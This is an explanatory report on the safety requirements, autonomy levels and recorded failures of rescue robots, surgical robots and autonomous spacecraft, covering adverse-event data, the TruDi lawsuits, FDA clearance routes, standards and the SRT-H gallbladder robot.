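# Safety Requirements for Rescue Robots, Surgical Robots and Autonomous Spacecraft, and the Cost of Their Failures

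## What are these machines, and how much do they decide for themselves?

Rescue robots search disaster sites and battlefields and bring injured people out. Surgical robots hold, move or cut tissue inside a patient's body, mostly with a surgeon at the controls. Autonomous spacecraft navigate and manoeuvre with little direction from the ground. Engineers have built all three kinds for decades, and most of them either follow a person's commands or run a fixed program. Others now choose some of their own actions, and a few do so with software trained on examples.

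A wrong choice by one of these machines can kill a patient, lose a mission or leave a casualty without help. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, name emergency response robots, surgical robots and AI-powered spacecraft as fields where safety assurance is essential. They argue that occasional accidents have kept such machines from winning the public trust needed for large-scale use, and that the remedy is a mathematical proof that failures stay below an agreed rate. Whether that is the right remedy depends partly on what the machines do today and how much they decide for themselves.

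### A casualty, a gallbladder and a satellite

The European Land Robot Trial (ELROB), a competition for unmanned ground vehicles, has a rescue event. ELROB's *Search and retrieval of human casualties in outdoor environments* (2025) describes the task for the June 2026 trial. The robot has about 30 minutes to find dummies, each 170 cm long and weighing 70 kg, and bring them back from a roughly known spot 50 to 75 metres away, beyond rubble, trenches and perhaps smoke. It may drag them by a strap. Under the rules, the robot should have the "highest possible autonomy", but in practice people have made many of the decisions. At the 2024 trial, a three-man team sat about a hundred metres from a dark tunnel and used remote control to steer a robot with a long gripper arm. Fraunhofer FKIE, which organised the trial, reports in *Seventeen international teams deliver impressive performance in the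 European Land Robot Trial* that the robot brought out two dummies in 22 minutes, one of them from the driver's seat of a car, without significant injuries.

The surgical example is SRT-H, an experimental robot from Johns Hopkins University that works on pig gallbladders. Axel Krieger, whose team trained the robot, told Science Friday that they concentrated on clipping and cutting the artery and the bile duct, which is one of three large portions of gallbladder removal. That portion has 17 steps, such as grabbing, clipping, cutting and changing tools. ZME Science reported that the robot completed all 17 in each of eight trials.

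The comparable task in orbit is a rendezvous. A servicing spacecraft matches its orbit to that of a client satellite and then closes in, using cameras to guide it from hundreds of metres away to within a few centimetres (ESA, *New tests for rendezvous and docking interoperability*, 2026). Two Impulse Space spacecraft recently came within 650 feet (about 200 metres) of each other (Wall, *2 private spacecraft zoom within 650 feet of each other*, 2026). *An Artificial CORTEX to Guide Satellite Rescue Missions* (Gough, 2026) describes a system in development with a more ambitious goal, which is to guide a repair craft to dock, without a pilot, with satellites that are inactive or no longer signal their presence.

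### Sensing, deciding, acting

All these machines run the same cycle. Sensors take a reading, such as a camera image, a distance or the force on a gripper. Software uses the reading to estimate the situation and select an action, which motors or thrusters carry out. The sensors then measure the changed situation and the cycle repeats, often many times a second. An embodied AI system, as defined by He and colleagues, is an AI model together with the physical machine it controls.

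The loop makes errors behave differently from errors in a chatbot or a spam filter. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, points out that physical dynamics can amplify a failure before anything corrects it. If a satellite's camera software overestimates the distance to the target, the craft brakes late, arrives faster than planned, and has less time to use the next, better reading. The same command can also be harmless in one state and harmful in another. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another survey, concludes that the command alone is not enough to judge whether an action is admissible. For example, "close the clip" is correct on the near side of the bile duct but causes a serious injury a few millimetres further on.

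The part of the loop that turns readings into actions can be one of two quite different kinds. In programmed control, an engineer writes the rule that determines how the machine responds to a reading. In a bone-milling robot, for example, the software holds a plan of the cavity to cut, the surgeon approves it, and the machine follows the path. An engineer can inspect the rule and work out what it will do for a given reading, though this is laborious for large programs and engineers miss some mistakes.

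A learned policy is a controller that developers train on data instead of writing its rules themselves. They choose a flexible mathematical function, commonly a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the outputs resemble good examples. SRT-H was trained on more than 16,000 surgical demonstrations, including recoveries from mistakes. Its learned planner issues instructions in ordinary language, and a second learned controller converts each instruction into movement. An earlier robot from the same team, STAR, operated on a live pig in 2022, but New Atlas reports that medical staff marked the tissue beforehand and the robot followed a blueprint. SRT-H instead adapts to what its cameras show, and according to ZME Science it corrected itself about six times per procedure on average. Learning is attractive because it produces corrections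 that no engineer wrote a rule for, but this also means engineers have no rule to consult to determine when the robot will fail to correct itself.

Feng and colleagues use "robot" for all machines in the field, including preprogrammed and remotely operated ones, and "embodied AI" only for systems whose control loop includes learned intelligence. By that definition, most surgical robots in hospitals are not embodied AI.

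A robot's appearance is a poor guide to how much it decides for itself. Cockerill (July 2026) reported in *World First* that humanoid robots had removed gallbladders from live pigs, but surgeons were operating the robots throughout.

### Levels of autonomy

A machine's level of autonomy is how much of a task it decides and carries out without a person. Surgery has the best-developed scale, with six levels from 0 to 5, which Yang and colleagues proposed and later authors have adapted. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) used a version that starts at level 1 to classify every surgical robot they could find that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale between 2015 and 2023.

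| Level | What the machine does | Example | Cleared robots, 2015–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Nothing of its own | A hand-held drill | Not counted |
| 1, robot assistance | Steadies, guides or transmits movements that the surgeon controls continuously | da Vinci, which surgeons steer from a console | 42 (86%) |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a preset action for one task | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet along a treatment map | 4 (8%) |
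| 3, conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for the individual patient and carries it out once the surgeon agrees | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants | 3 (6%) |
| 4, high autonomy | Performs a whole procedure with minimal intervention | None cleared | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | Operates with no person involved | None cleared | 0 |

Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 database records to find these 49 robots. All three level 3 robots were first cleared by 2015, and none was added at that level in the next eight years. Three of the four level 2 robots were first cleared in 2017 or later. Manufacturers reported machine learning to the FDA for only two robots, which used it for tasks such as pointing the camera, measuring in three dimensions and aligning the patient with the system. Three more robots were marketed with machine-learning features that did not appear in the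 FDA's summary documents, and the review does not explain why. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data in their submissions, including all three at level 3.

The review counts designs, so a system in thousands of hospitals gets the same weight as one that hardly sold. Its figures cover 2015–2023 and omit anything the FDA has cleared since. No newer count seems to have replaced it, and *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, from August 2026, and *The robotic PIANO*, from October 2026, both still rely on those figures.

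Level numbers also look more exact than they are. Lee and colleagues put bone milling at level 3. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put the same kind of machine at level 4, along with laser eye surgery, because the machine, not the hand, removes the tissue. They also describe the cardiac pacemaker as level 5 "in all but name", since it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician in the loop. Their examples show that autonomy in medicine is not new. But the pacemaker makes a narrow decision by a programmed rule, so its long acceptance provides little evidence about a learned policy that must recognise a bile duct. Lee and colleagues caution that the levels do not classify risk, which depends on the procedure.

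On a comparable scale, most rescue robots would sit at level 1, with some driving and searching at level 2. Fraunhofer FKIE's *ELROB 2026* (2026) reports that the jury at the 2026 land robot trial saw substantial progress in autonomy, but that none of the systems fully met all the requirements. Spacecraft are further along in navigation. SatNews' *NASA Demonstrates GPS-Free Autonomous Spacecraft Navigation System on Starling Swarm* (2026) reports that satellites in NASA's Starling swarm have navigated autonomously without GPS. A few missions have also flown AI on board, but unpiloted docking with a dead satellite is still under development, as CORTEX illustrates.

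### The vocabulary of safety

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a blade near an artery. In casualty rescue, one hazard arises before the robot starts dragging an unconscious person, because it must first change their posture, and a careless pull can injure a joint or the spine. *Finding Biomechanically Safe Trajectories for Robot Manipulation of the Human Body* (2023) addresses this step by giving the motion planner limits derived from injury biomechanics, so that it searches only among movements the body should tolerate. The paper tests this approach mainly in simulation.

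Residual risk is the probability of harm that remains after all safety measures are in place. A gripping robot that still drops one item in ten thousand has a residual risk of 0.0001 per item. He and colleagues write it as an average:

residual risk = E[f(x)]

Here x is a scenario, meaning one complete sequence of events, and f(x) is 1 if the scenario ends unsafely and 0 if it does not. E is the average over all scenarios, weighted by how likely each one is. The weights depend on both the machine and its surroundings, so a robot's residual risk changes when it moves from a dry tunnel to a flooded one, or from routine patients to patients with scarred tissue, even if its software stays the same.

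A safe state is a condition the machine can enter after a fault without causing further harm. For example, a servicing satellite that loses sight of its target can back away to a distance at which the two cannot collide. Stopping is often the wrong choice, even though it is the obvious one for many machines. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* observes that stopping can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in contact with a person. A rescue robot carrying a casualty is bearing a load and touching a person, and it may also be balancing. Nor is a surgical robot in a safe state if it freezes with a clip half closed on an artery.

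Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system always meets a stated property. For example, engineers might prove that a satellite's guidance program never commands a closing speed above a set limit. The proof covers every scenario in the model, including those no tester would think of, but it depends on the model's assumptions. If the engineers assumed that thrusters shut off on command and one sticks open, the proof no longer applies to the craft in orbit.

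### Why mistakes in these fields are hard to recover from

In all three fields, harm often cannot be undone. Feng and colleagues treat this as typical of embodied systems in general, so they list recovery after a failure as a separate requirement from robustness before it. A surgeon can sometimes repair a severed bile duct, but only with another operation and further risk. Most satellites cannot be repaired in orbit. ESA describes today's missions as "one-shot affairs" that last until the fuel runs out, so a collision or wasting all the fuel ends them.

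The usual safeguard against an unreliable machine is to have a person stand by. Current level 2 and level 3 surgical robots depend on this, since the surgeon must review what the machine is going to do. The safeguard works less well once the machine is moving. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that human intervention gives limited protection when people notice a deviation too late or lack the information, time or authority to act on it. A surgeon stands next to the patient but may have only a fraction of a second to react before a blade crosses a vessel. The operator of a rescue robot sees only through its cameras, and loses that view in smoke or when the radio link fails. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel each way between Earth and Mars, so operators can't steer a probe there in real time.

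Robots also get little practice under real conditions. Rescue teams cannot stage real disasters to train a robot, so they rehearse with dummies. Surgical researchers use pig organs, and space agencies use laboratory mock-ups. He and colleagues accept that real-world testing would give more reliable evidence, but say that cost, time and danger to life and property rule it out at scale. Developers therefore rely on simulation, where a machine can attempt the same approach a million times overnight. Simulated tissue, rubble and satellites never exactly match real ones, and He and colleagues warn that the difference can lead developers to underestimate the risk.

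## What has gone wrong in robotic and AI-guided surgery, and what did it cost?

The long record of surgical robot failures in ordinary use comes almost entirely from machines that a surgeon steers throughout. It gives a base rate of patient harm for robots that make almost no decisions of their own, which can be used to judge more autonomous devices. The evidence on devices that use AI is newer and much thinner. Most of it also comes from adverse event reports, which are reports to a regulator that a device malfunctioned or that a patient was harmed while it was in use. In the United States, the FDA collects them in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The reports do not establish what caused the malfunction or harm.

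### Surgeon-controlled robots from 2000 to 2013

In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) studied the years 2000 to 2013, when most robotic surgery in the United States used the da Vinci system. They wrote a program to search 2.9 million MAUDE records for reports involving surgical robots and extract details from the free-text descriptions, then checked its output by hand. They found 10,624 events, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures over the period. The rate of injuries and deaths was about 83 per 100,000 procedures and stayed roughly level from 2007 onwards.

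Five kinds of malfunction injured patients or delayed operations. In the table, a converted operation is one the surgeon finished without the robot, using hand-held keyhole instruments or a larger incision. The table counts some reports in more than one row.

| Malfunction | Reports (share of all) | Injuries | Deaths | Operations converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 (14.7%) | 119 | 1 | 38 |
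| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 (10.5%) | 193 | 0 | 18 |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 (10.1%) | 52 | 2 | 93 |
| System errors | 536 (5.0%) | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Loss or blurring of the video image | 275 (2.6%) | 18 | 0 | 145 |

The two most common malfunctions are failures of conventional hardware, in which an instrument tip breaks off or its insulation burns through and current jumps to nearby tissue. Hardware is also the main problem in orthopaedics. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) counted 546 events in robot-assisted hip replacements between 2017 and 2021, of which 304 were hardware failures during the operation. Some reports of "unintended operation" describe movements that the surgeon did not command, but the category also includes instruments that the system failed to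 recognise or that would not open or close.

System errors injured few people but stopped many operations. The da Vinci reports a system error when it detects a fault that it cannot clear. The staff then have to restart the robot or, if the fault is more serious, stop using it. Surgeons converted 62% of the operations that had a system error, which means they finished them without the robot. System errors and video failures together accounted for 7.4% of the reports but 59% of all conversions. Stopping the robot was usually safe because a surgeon was there to finish the operation, but it would not be a safe state for a robot working without a surgeon.

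The reports are less informative about why patients died. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the 86 death reports filed up to 2012 and found that the reporters blamed the inherent risks of surgery in half of them and a mistake by the surgeon or staff in 7%. Almost a third gave no usable information. Of the 410 injury reports they read, 62% involved a device malfunction.

Failures also had a single cause less often than these percentages imply. In one cardiothoracic operation, an electronic component failed and the robot raised an error that the team had little training to handle and could not clear. The surgeon chose to move the camera by hand instead of converting to a non-robotic procedure. The operation ran very long, the gas holding the surgical space open escaped, and the patient was injured. A change to the component, the training or the decision might have prevented the injury.

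Between 2007 and 2013, robotic surgery had about 52 reported deaths per 100,000 procedures in cardiothoracic and head and neck surgery, compared with fewer than 6 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Cardiothoracic and head and neck operations are harder, and surgeons had less practice doing them with a robot. Many of the patients who had them would have been at higher risk with any method.

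### Newer figures and newer robots

In the most recent large analysis, *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, Hsieh and Huang (2025) found 66,651 MAUDE reports on da Vinci systems between January 2015 and June 2025, a period with an estimated 15.9 million da Vinci operations. The reports included 55 injuries, 3 deaths and 22 conversions per 100,000 operations.

The combined figure of 58 injuries and deaths is lower than the 83 for the earlier period, but this does not show that the robots have become safer. The 15.9 million operations appear to be a worldwide count, whereas Alemzadeh and colleagues divided by the number of American procedures only. MAUDE is an American database, so operations abroad probably add more to the number of procedures than to the number of reports.

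Comparisons between models are more informative, though still rough. Hsieh and Huang found that the da Vinci SP, which passes all its instruments through a single incision, had about 30 times the rate of reported injuries of the standard X and Xi models, and about 6 times the rate of deaths. Surgeons may use the SP for different operations and have less experience with it, so its design may not explain the whole gap.

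Hugo, a competing robot made by Medtronic, has also malfunctioned more often than the da Vinci. A systematic review, *Comparative outcomes of Hugo RAS and Versius surgical systems versus da Vinci*, cites one study of urological operations in which technical failures occurred in 14% of Hugo cases and 0.5% of da Vinci cases. None of the studies reported patient harm from these malfunctions, and a software update in March 2024 addressed many of them. The da Vinci's base rate is that of a mature product, so a new robot may malfunction much more often at first, even when a surgeon controls every movement.

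### The TruDi navigation system

Ear, nose and throat surgeons use the TruDi Navigation System in sinus operations. It shows the surgeon where the instruments are inside the patient's head, but it is not a robot because it moves nothing. An autonomous robot would need the same kind of position estimate, but would act on it directly.

In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that TruDi's software would use machine learning. Reuters investigated what followed, and Tuoi Tre News published its report as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). According to Acclarent, the machine-learning part of the software identifies segments of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

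In the roughly three years that TruDi was on sale before the change, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since the change, it has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least 10 people were hurt between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly happened because the system misreported where the surgeons' instruments were. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and in another case the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

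Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. In June 2022, Erin Ralph's surgeon inflated a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. Her suit alleges that TruDi misdirected the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery, one of the main vessels supplying the brain. A clot formed and she had a stroke. She spent five days in intensive care, and surgeons removed part of her skull to give the brain room to swell. More than a year later, she still had trouble walking without a brace. Donna Fernihough had the same kind of operation in May 2023. One of her carotid arteries was also damaged, and she had a stroke that day. Her suit alleges that Acclarent rushed the AI to market and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of it. Reuters could not verify the allegations in either suit.

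Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any injury. In June 2024, the Texas Court of Appeals told the trial court to vacate an order it had granted Ralph (*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, 2024). That ruling did not decide her claim, and both suits were still open in February 2026.

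Two details make the cases harder to interpret. The same surgeon performed both operations, so they are not independent evidence about the device. He had also been a consultant to Acclarent, which paid him more than $550,000 in fees between 2014 and 2024.

It is also technically difficult to tell whether the AI caused the alleged errors. Most of them concern where the instrument was, while Acclarent's description of the AI concerns anatomy and routes. Any navigation system, with or without AI, has to track the instrument and match its position to the patient's scan, and a mistake in either step would show the instrument in the wrong place on the screen. The AI could also mislead a surgeon, for instance by marking the edge of a sinus in the wrong place. Telling these causes apart would require the system's logs and the patient's scans, and adverse event reports seldom contain either.

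### Why a rise in reports does not show that AI caused it

Reports about TruDi rose from fewer than three a year to roughly 25. The Reuters investigation does not include the number of operations in either period, so this increase does not show whether each operation became more dangerous. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the risk per operation would be about the same as before.

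Reporting habits can also change, as they did with the da Vinci robot. CMAJ, the journal of the Canadian Medical Association, reported that the FDA received 3,697 reports on the robot in the first ten months of 2013, up from 1,595 in all of 2012. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that 938 of the 1,391 injury reports in their 14 years of data arrived in 2013 alone. But many of the reports described older events, and when they sorted injuries and deaths by the date of the operation, the rate per procedure was flat. The manufacturer had changed its reporting practices in 2012, and in early 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery. An announcement that a device now contains AI, followed by lawsuits, could plausibly increase reporting in a similar way.

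The number of reports also does not always match the number of events, because the FDA sometimes receives several reports of the same incident, and a single report can describe more than one problem. In Graefe and colleagues' hip data, for example, 521 reports contained 546 events.

Even an accurate report about an AI device may not concern its AI. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, on devices that the FDA lists as using AI, but only about 115 mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. In 16 reports, users complained that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed these reports itself and concluded that the device had missed only one event, and that some of the other reports were due to problems displaying the data. According to Tuoi Tre News, the company declined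 to explain fully what went wrong in each case.

Some of these weaknesses can make the danger look smaller than it is. Hospitals and manufacturers fail to report many events, and Alemzadeh and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. They found 0.46 malfunctions per 100 procedures in MAUDE, while individual hospitals had published an average of 3 per 100. TruDi may therefore have injured more people than the reports suggest, though its AI may have injured no one. The increase is a good reason to investigate the device. To settle the question, investigators would need a register of every operation that records which software version was running, so they could compare injury rates with and without the AI.

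### What the failures cost

The most serious harm is to patients. Hsieh and Huang's rates imply about 490 reported deaths and 8,800 reported injuries in ten and a half years of da Vinci surgery. The robot did not cause all of them, and some would have happened in any operation.

Abandoned and converted operations are less serious per case, but they are better documented because the manufacturer keeps its own records. Pham (2025), in *AUA 2025*, analyses all 1,835,192 procedures performed worldwide with the da Vinci X and Xi in 2022. The system issued at least one fault alert in 2.45% of them. Teams aborted 0.07% (about 1,300 operations) and converted 0.05% (about 900). For the patient, an aborted operation can mean a second anaesthetic on another day, and a conversion can mean a larger wound. The conversion rate is more than twice the rate Hsieh and Huang found in MAUDE, and the abort rate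 is more than 30 times theirs. The two sources may define an aborted operation differently, but a gap that large also suggests that most such events are never reported to the FDA.

Lawsuits are the only cost with a dollar figure. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 American malpractice cases from 2006 to 2021. Payments averaged $1.25 million and ranged from about $10,000 to $5 million, though the defence won 78% of verdicts in the later years. The largest award followed a hysterectomy in which the patient died of sepsis from an undetected bowel perforation. A gallbladder case settled for $700,000 over a claim that a robot arm had moved spontaneously and torn the patient's liver. The total cost is unknown because some settlements are confidential.

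Of these claims, 82% alleged negligent surgery, whereas malfunctions predominate in the MAUDE injury reports. Cases reach these sources in different ways. Manufacturers and distributors filed 98% of the reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues studied, and a surgeon's error is less likely to be recorded in a database about devices. Malpractice lawyers look for someone who was negligent, so neither source gives the true proportion of human and machine error.

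The last consequence is a recall, in which the manufacturer corrects a device or withdraws it from use. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls, counting a recall once for each device it covered. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls, covering about 935,000 units, and delay or loss of function accounted for another 44, covering about 756,000 units. The letter doesn't report how much the recalls cost.

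Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices that the FDA clears by the same route. Many of the AI devices were new, so late recalls had not had time to happen, which inflates the early share. Survival figures, which allow for this, still show more first recalls in the first year than later. About 3.4% of the AI devices had a first recall in year one, compared with roughly 1.5% a year over the next two years and less than 1% a year after that.

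A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found fewer recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices it covered, a median of 458 days after authorisation. The most common problems were with how people used the devices, slightly ahead of software faults. Manufacturers had recalled 12% of the devices that combined software with hardware and 2% of those that were software alone. Every surgical robot is in the first group, but its higher recall rate may come from hardware faults rather than the AI. More than three-quarters of the 903 devices were for radiology, so neither study is much evidence about surgery in particular.

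The two studies also differ on whether clinical testing prevents recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but the difference shrank after adjusting for other device features, and what remained could have been due to chance. Lee, Kramer and colleagues suspect that the FDA's usual clearance route, which does not require a prospective trial on patients, lets early failures through.

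## What must a surgical robot satisfy before it operates on a patient?

In most of the recorded surgical failures, a surgeon was at the controls and could finish the operation by hand. A robot that chooses its own movements must do some of that surgeon's work, such as noticing that the anatomy looks wrong or that a vessel is bleeding. The table lists six requirements based on how operations go wrong, each with something engineers could check.

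| Demand | What can happen otherwise | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of forbidden tissue | The robot clips the wrong duct or cuts into a tumour | Distance from the blade to the protected structure |
| Limit force and energy | Tissue tears or burns | Force at the tip, and where and how long current flows |
| Keep the pivot point at the body wall still | The instrument's shaft tears the wall | Distance between the shaft and the entry point |
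| Detect bleeding | Blood hides the anatomy and the patient loses it unnoticed | Time from the start of a bleed to the alarm |
| Hand over to a surgeon in time | The surgeon takes control after the injury | Time left before harm at the current speed |
| Stop without leaving a vessel open | The patient bleeds while the robot stands idle | A defined way to end every step safely |

Staying out of forbidden tissue mainly requires recognizing it. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries. In 97% of them, the primary cause was the surgeon mistaking the common bile duct, which carries bile to the gut, for the cystic duct, which leads only to the gallbladder. Poor technique accounted for the other 3%, so steadier movement by a robot would prevent few of these injuries.

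To avoid cutting the wrong structure during gallbladder removal, surgeons have a rule called the critical view of safety. They should cut nothing until they have cleared enough tissue to see that only two structures enter the gallbladder. Audits of operation videos found that surgeons achieved this view in only 9% to 16% of cases. A robot could apply the rule every time, but a policy trained on ordinary operations would learn mostly from examples in which the surgeon had not followed it. Once the robot has located the tissue it must not cut, software can enforce a boundary around it, and engineers have formally verified at least one such boundary controller.

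In keyhole surgery, instruments enter the body through a trocar, a short tube in the abdominal wall. The instrument's shaft can tilt, roll and slide in and out, but it must not shift sideways where it crosses the wall. General-purpose robot arms have no hinge at this pivot point, so their software has to coordinate all the joints to keep the point still.

A robot must be able to measure force to stay within a force limit. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Intuitive announced in September 2026 that its da Vinci 5 had European clearance for force feedback. Force feedback lets the surgeon feel how hard an instrument is pressing, and an autonomous robot could use the same measurement to stop itself. Energy needs a separate limit because electrosurgery cuts and seals tissue with an electric current, which can burn the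 wrong tissue even if the instrument moves as planned.

Bleeding is hard to study in the laboratory because organs outside the body have no blood pressure. Software can search surgical camera video for bleeding and other adverse events, but Mascagni and colleagues say the field is still at the proof-of-concept stage.

### When freezing is safe

Many robots respond to a fault by locking their joints. This is a safe state for a surgical robot if its instruments are clear of tissue, or if it is between cuts and no vessel is open. At other moments, locking can injure the patient. A live electrode that stops moving keeps heating the same spot, so the robot has to switch off the current before it locks. A grasper that locks while holding an organ can tear it as the patient breathes. If the robot locks after cutting an artery but before closing it, the patient bleeds until someone else closes the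 artery.

Waiting can also do harm when nothing is bleeding. During kidney surgery, the team often clamps the blood supply, and the kidney can tolerate this only for a limited time. A robot that stops to wait for help uses up some of that time.

The right response therefore depends on the step. Before a clip starts to close, the robot can open its jaws and withdraw. Once the clip is partly closed, finishing the movement may be safer than stopping. After a cut, the robot may need to keep hold of the vessel until a surgeon takes over. Designers must plan these responses in advance, and the surgeon needs enough warning to use them.

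### How the FDA authorises a surgical robot

A surgical robot can reach American patients by one of three routes. Of the 49 robots in Lee and colleagues' review, 44 took the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer compares its device with a "predicate" that is already legally on sale. The other five took the De Novo route, which is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The FDA reserves the third and strictest route, premarket approval, for high-risk devices.

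FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions* (2023), a draft guidance document, explains the comparison. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or different ones that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and leave it as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory and animal tests can often establish this. When they do, a trial on patients is unnecessary, and US law bars the agency from demanding more evidence than it needs. The draft lists four situations in which the FDA may still need clinical data:

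- the new device is for a different condition or group of patients
- its technology differs from the predicate's
- laboratory and animal tests cannot settle the comparison
- the predicate turns out to have a new or greater risk.

The comparison is reasonable for a new version of a familiar instrument. Over many rounds, however, small differences can add up to a machine quite unlike the original, an effect Lee and colleagues call "predicate creep". In 1993 the FDA cleared its first surgical robot, AESOP, which positioned the camera. The agency put it in the moderate-risk class, where surgical robots have remained, even those that mill bone while the surgeon watches.

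AI makes the comparison harder. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation, told Reuters that makers of AI devices satisfy the rules by citing older devices without AI, and that this traditional approach is inadequate. TruDi, for instance, gained machine learning after it went on sale. A robot that decides where to cut would probably raise safety questions that a surgeon-steered robot does not, which should rule out the 510(k) route. Lee and colleagues report speculation that robots at levels 4 and 5 will need premarket approval.

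The FDA's current position, set out in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, is that robotically assisted devices are not really robots, because they can operate only while a surgeon directly controls them. The agency cleared these devices for operations such as hysterectomy and prostate removal on the basis of 30 days of patient follow-up, and it has not authorised any specifically for treating cancer. Thirty days is long enough to find many bleeds and infections but too short to find out whether a robot left part of a tumour behind.

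Developers may want to retrain a surgical robot's learned software after the device is on sale. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer agree such changes with the agency in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they will have. If the FDA accepts it, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. The safety of the changes depends largely on the tests in the plan.

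All these routes also need reviewers who can judge the evidence. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency's main unit for assessing medical AI lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025, through layoffs and voluntary departures. These scientists tried to "break" the models in submitted devices by testing them in varied clinical situations. A second unit, which wrote AI device policy, lost about a third of its staff of around 30. Two former employees said the workload had since nearly doubled for some reviewers.

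The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, replied that the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to other products and continues to recruit AI experts. Fierce Biotech's *FDA works to reverse layoffs, rehire lost staff* reports that the government reversed some of the layoffs within about a week. But the FDA as a whole lost about 21% of its workforce between September 2024 and January 2026, according to MedTech Dive. The publication asked the department several times for the device centre's current headcount and got no answer.

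### The technical standards

Three international standards set out much of the engineering work behind a submission. Manufacturers also use them in Europe, where the EU AI Act adds duties.

ISO 14971, the risk management standard, requires the manufacturer to list the hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from each, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the manufacturer must reduce it, preferably through a safer design, then through protective measures, and only as a last resort through warnings and training. For an electrosurgical robot, these three steps might be a lower-powered electrode, an automatic cut-off and a warning in the manual. The manufacturer then judges the remaining risk by its own criteria, because the standard does not set an acceptable level.

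IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical software, defines three safety classes. Class A software cannot cause an unacceptable risk of injury, while Class C software could contribute to death or serious injury and requires the most detailed design records and tests. When assigning the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, because engineers have no agreed way to calculate the probability of a software failure. The proposal for provable safety by He and colleagues depends on calculating such a probability. The standard also expects engineers to check each part of the program against a specification, but nobody writes a specification for the individual numbers in a neural network.

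IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for surgical robots to the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment. It covers basic safety and "essential performance", meaning functions whose loss would put the patient at unacceptable risk. Its title refers to "robotically assisted surgical equipment", which suggests a machine that helps a surgeon. A technical report, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, grades autonomy in medical robots, but Lee and colleagues criticise it for concentrating on technical measures and leaving out how people and robots work together.

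### SRT-H: correcting mistakes as they happen

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that the SRT-H robot successfully clipped and cut eight pig gallbladders that were outside the body and that it had not encountered in training. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) lists about 18,000 training demonstrations on more than 30 other gallbladders. A public dataset, *ImitateCholec*, has matching figures and appears to contain the same recordings, about 20 hours in total.

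SRT-H has two levels. The upper level, the planner, uses the camera images to produce the next task, a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that indicates which of the two to use. The lower level controls the movements and receives only the chosen instruction. It carries on with the task unless the flag is on, in which case it makes the correction first.

To teach the policy to correct itself, the researchers recorded some demonstrations in which the operator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then showed how to recover. In one of the published videos, the clip applier moves toward both tubes at once, and the upper level redirects it to one. In other videos, the applier overshoots its target or the gripper misses the gallbladder.

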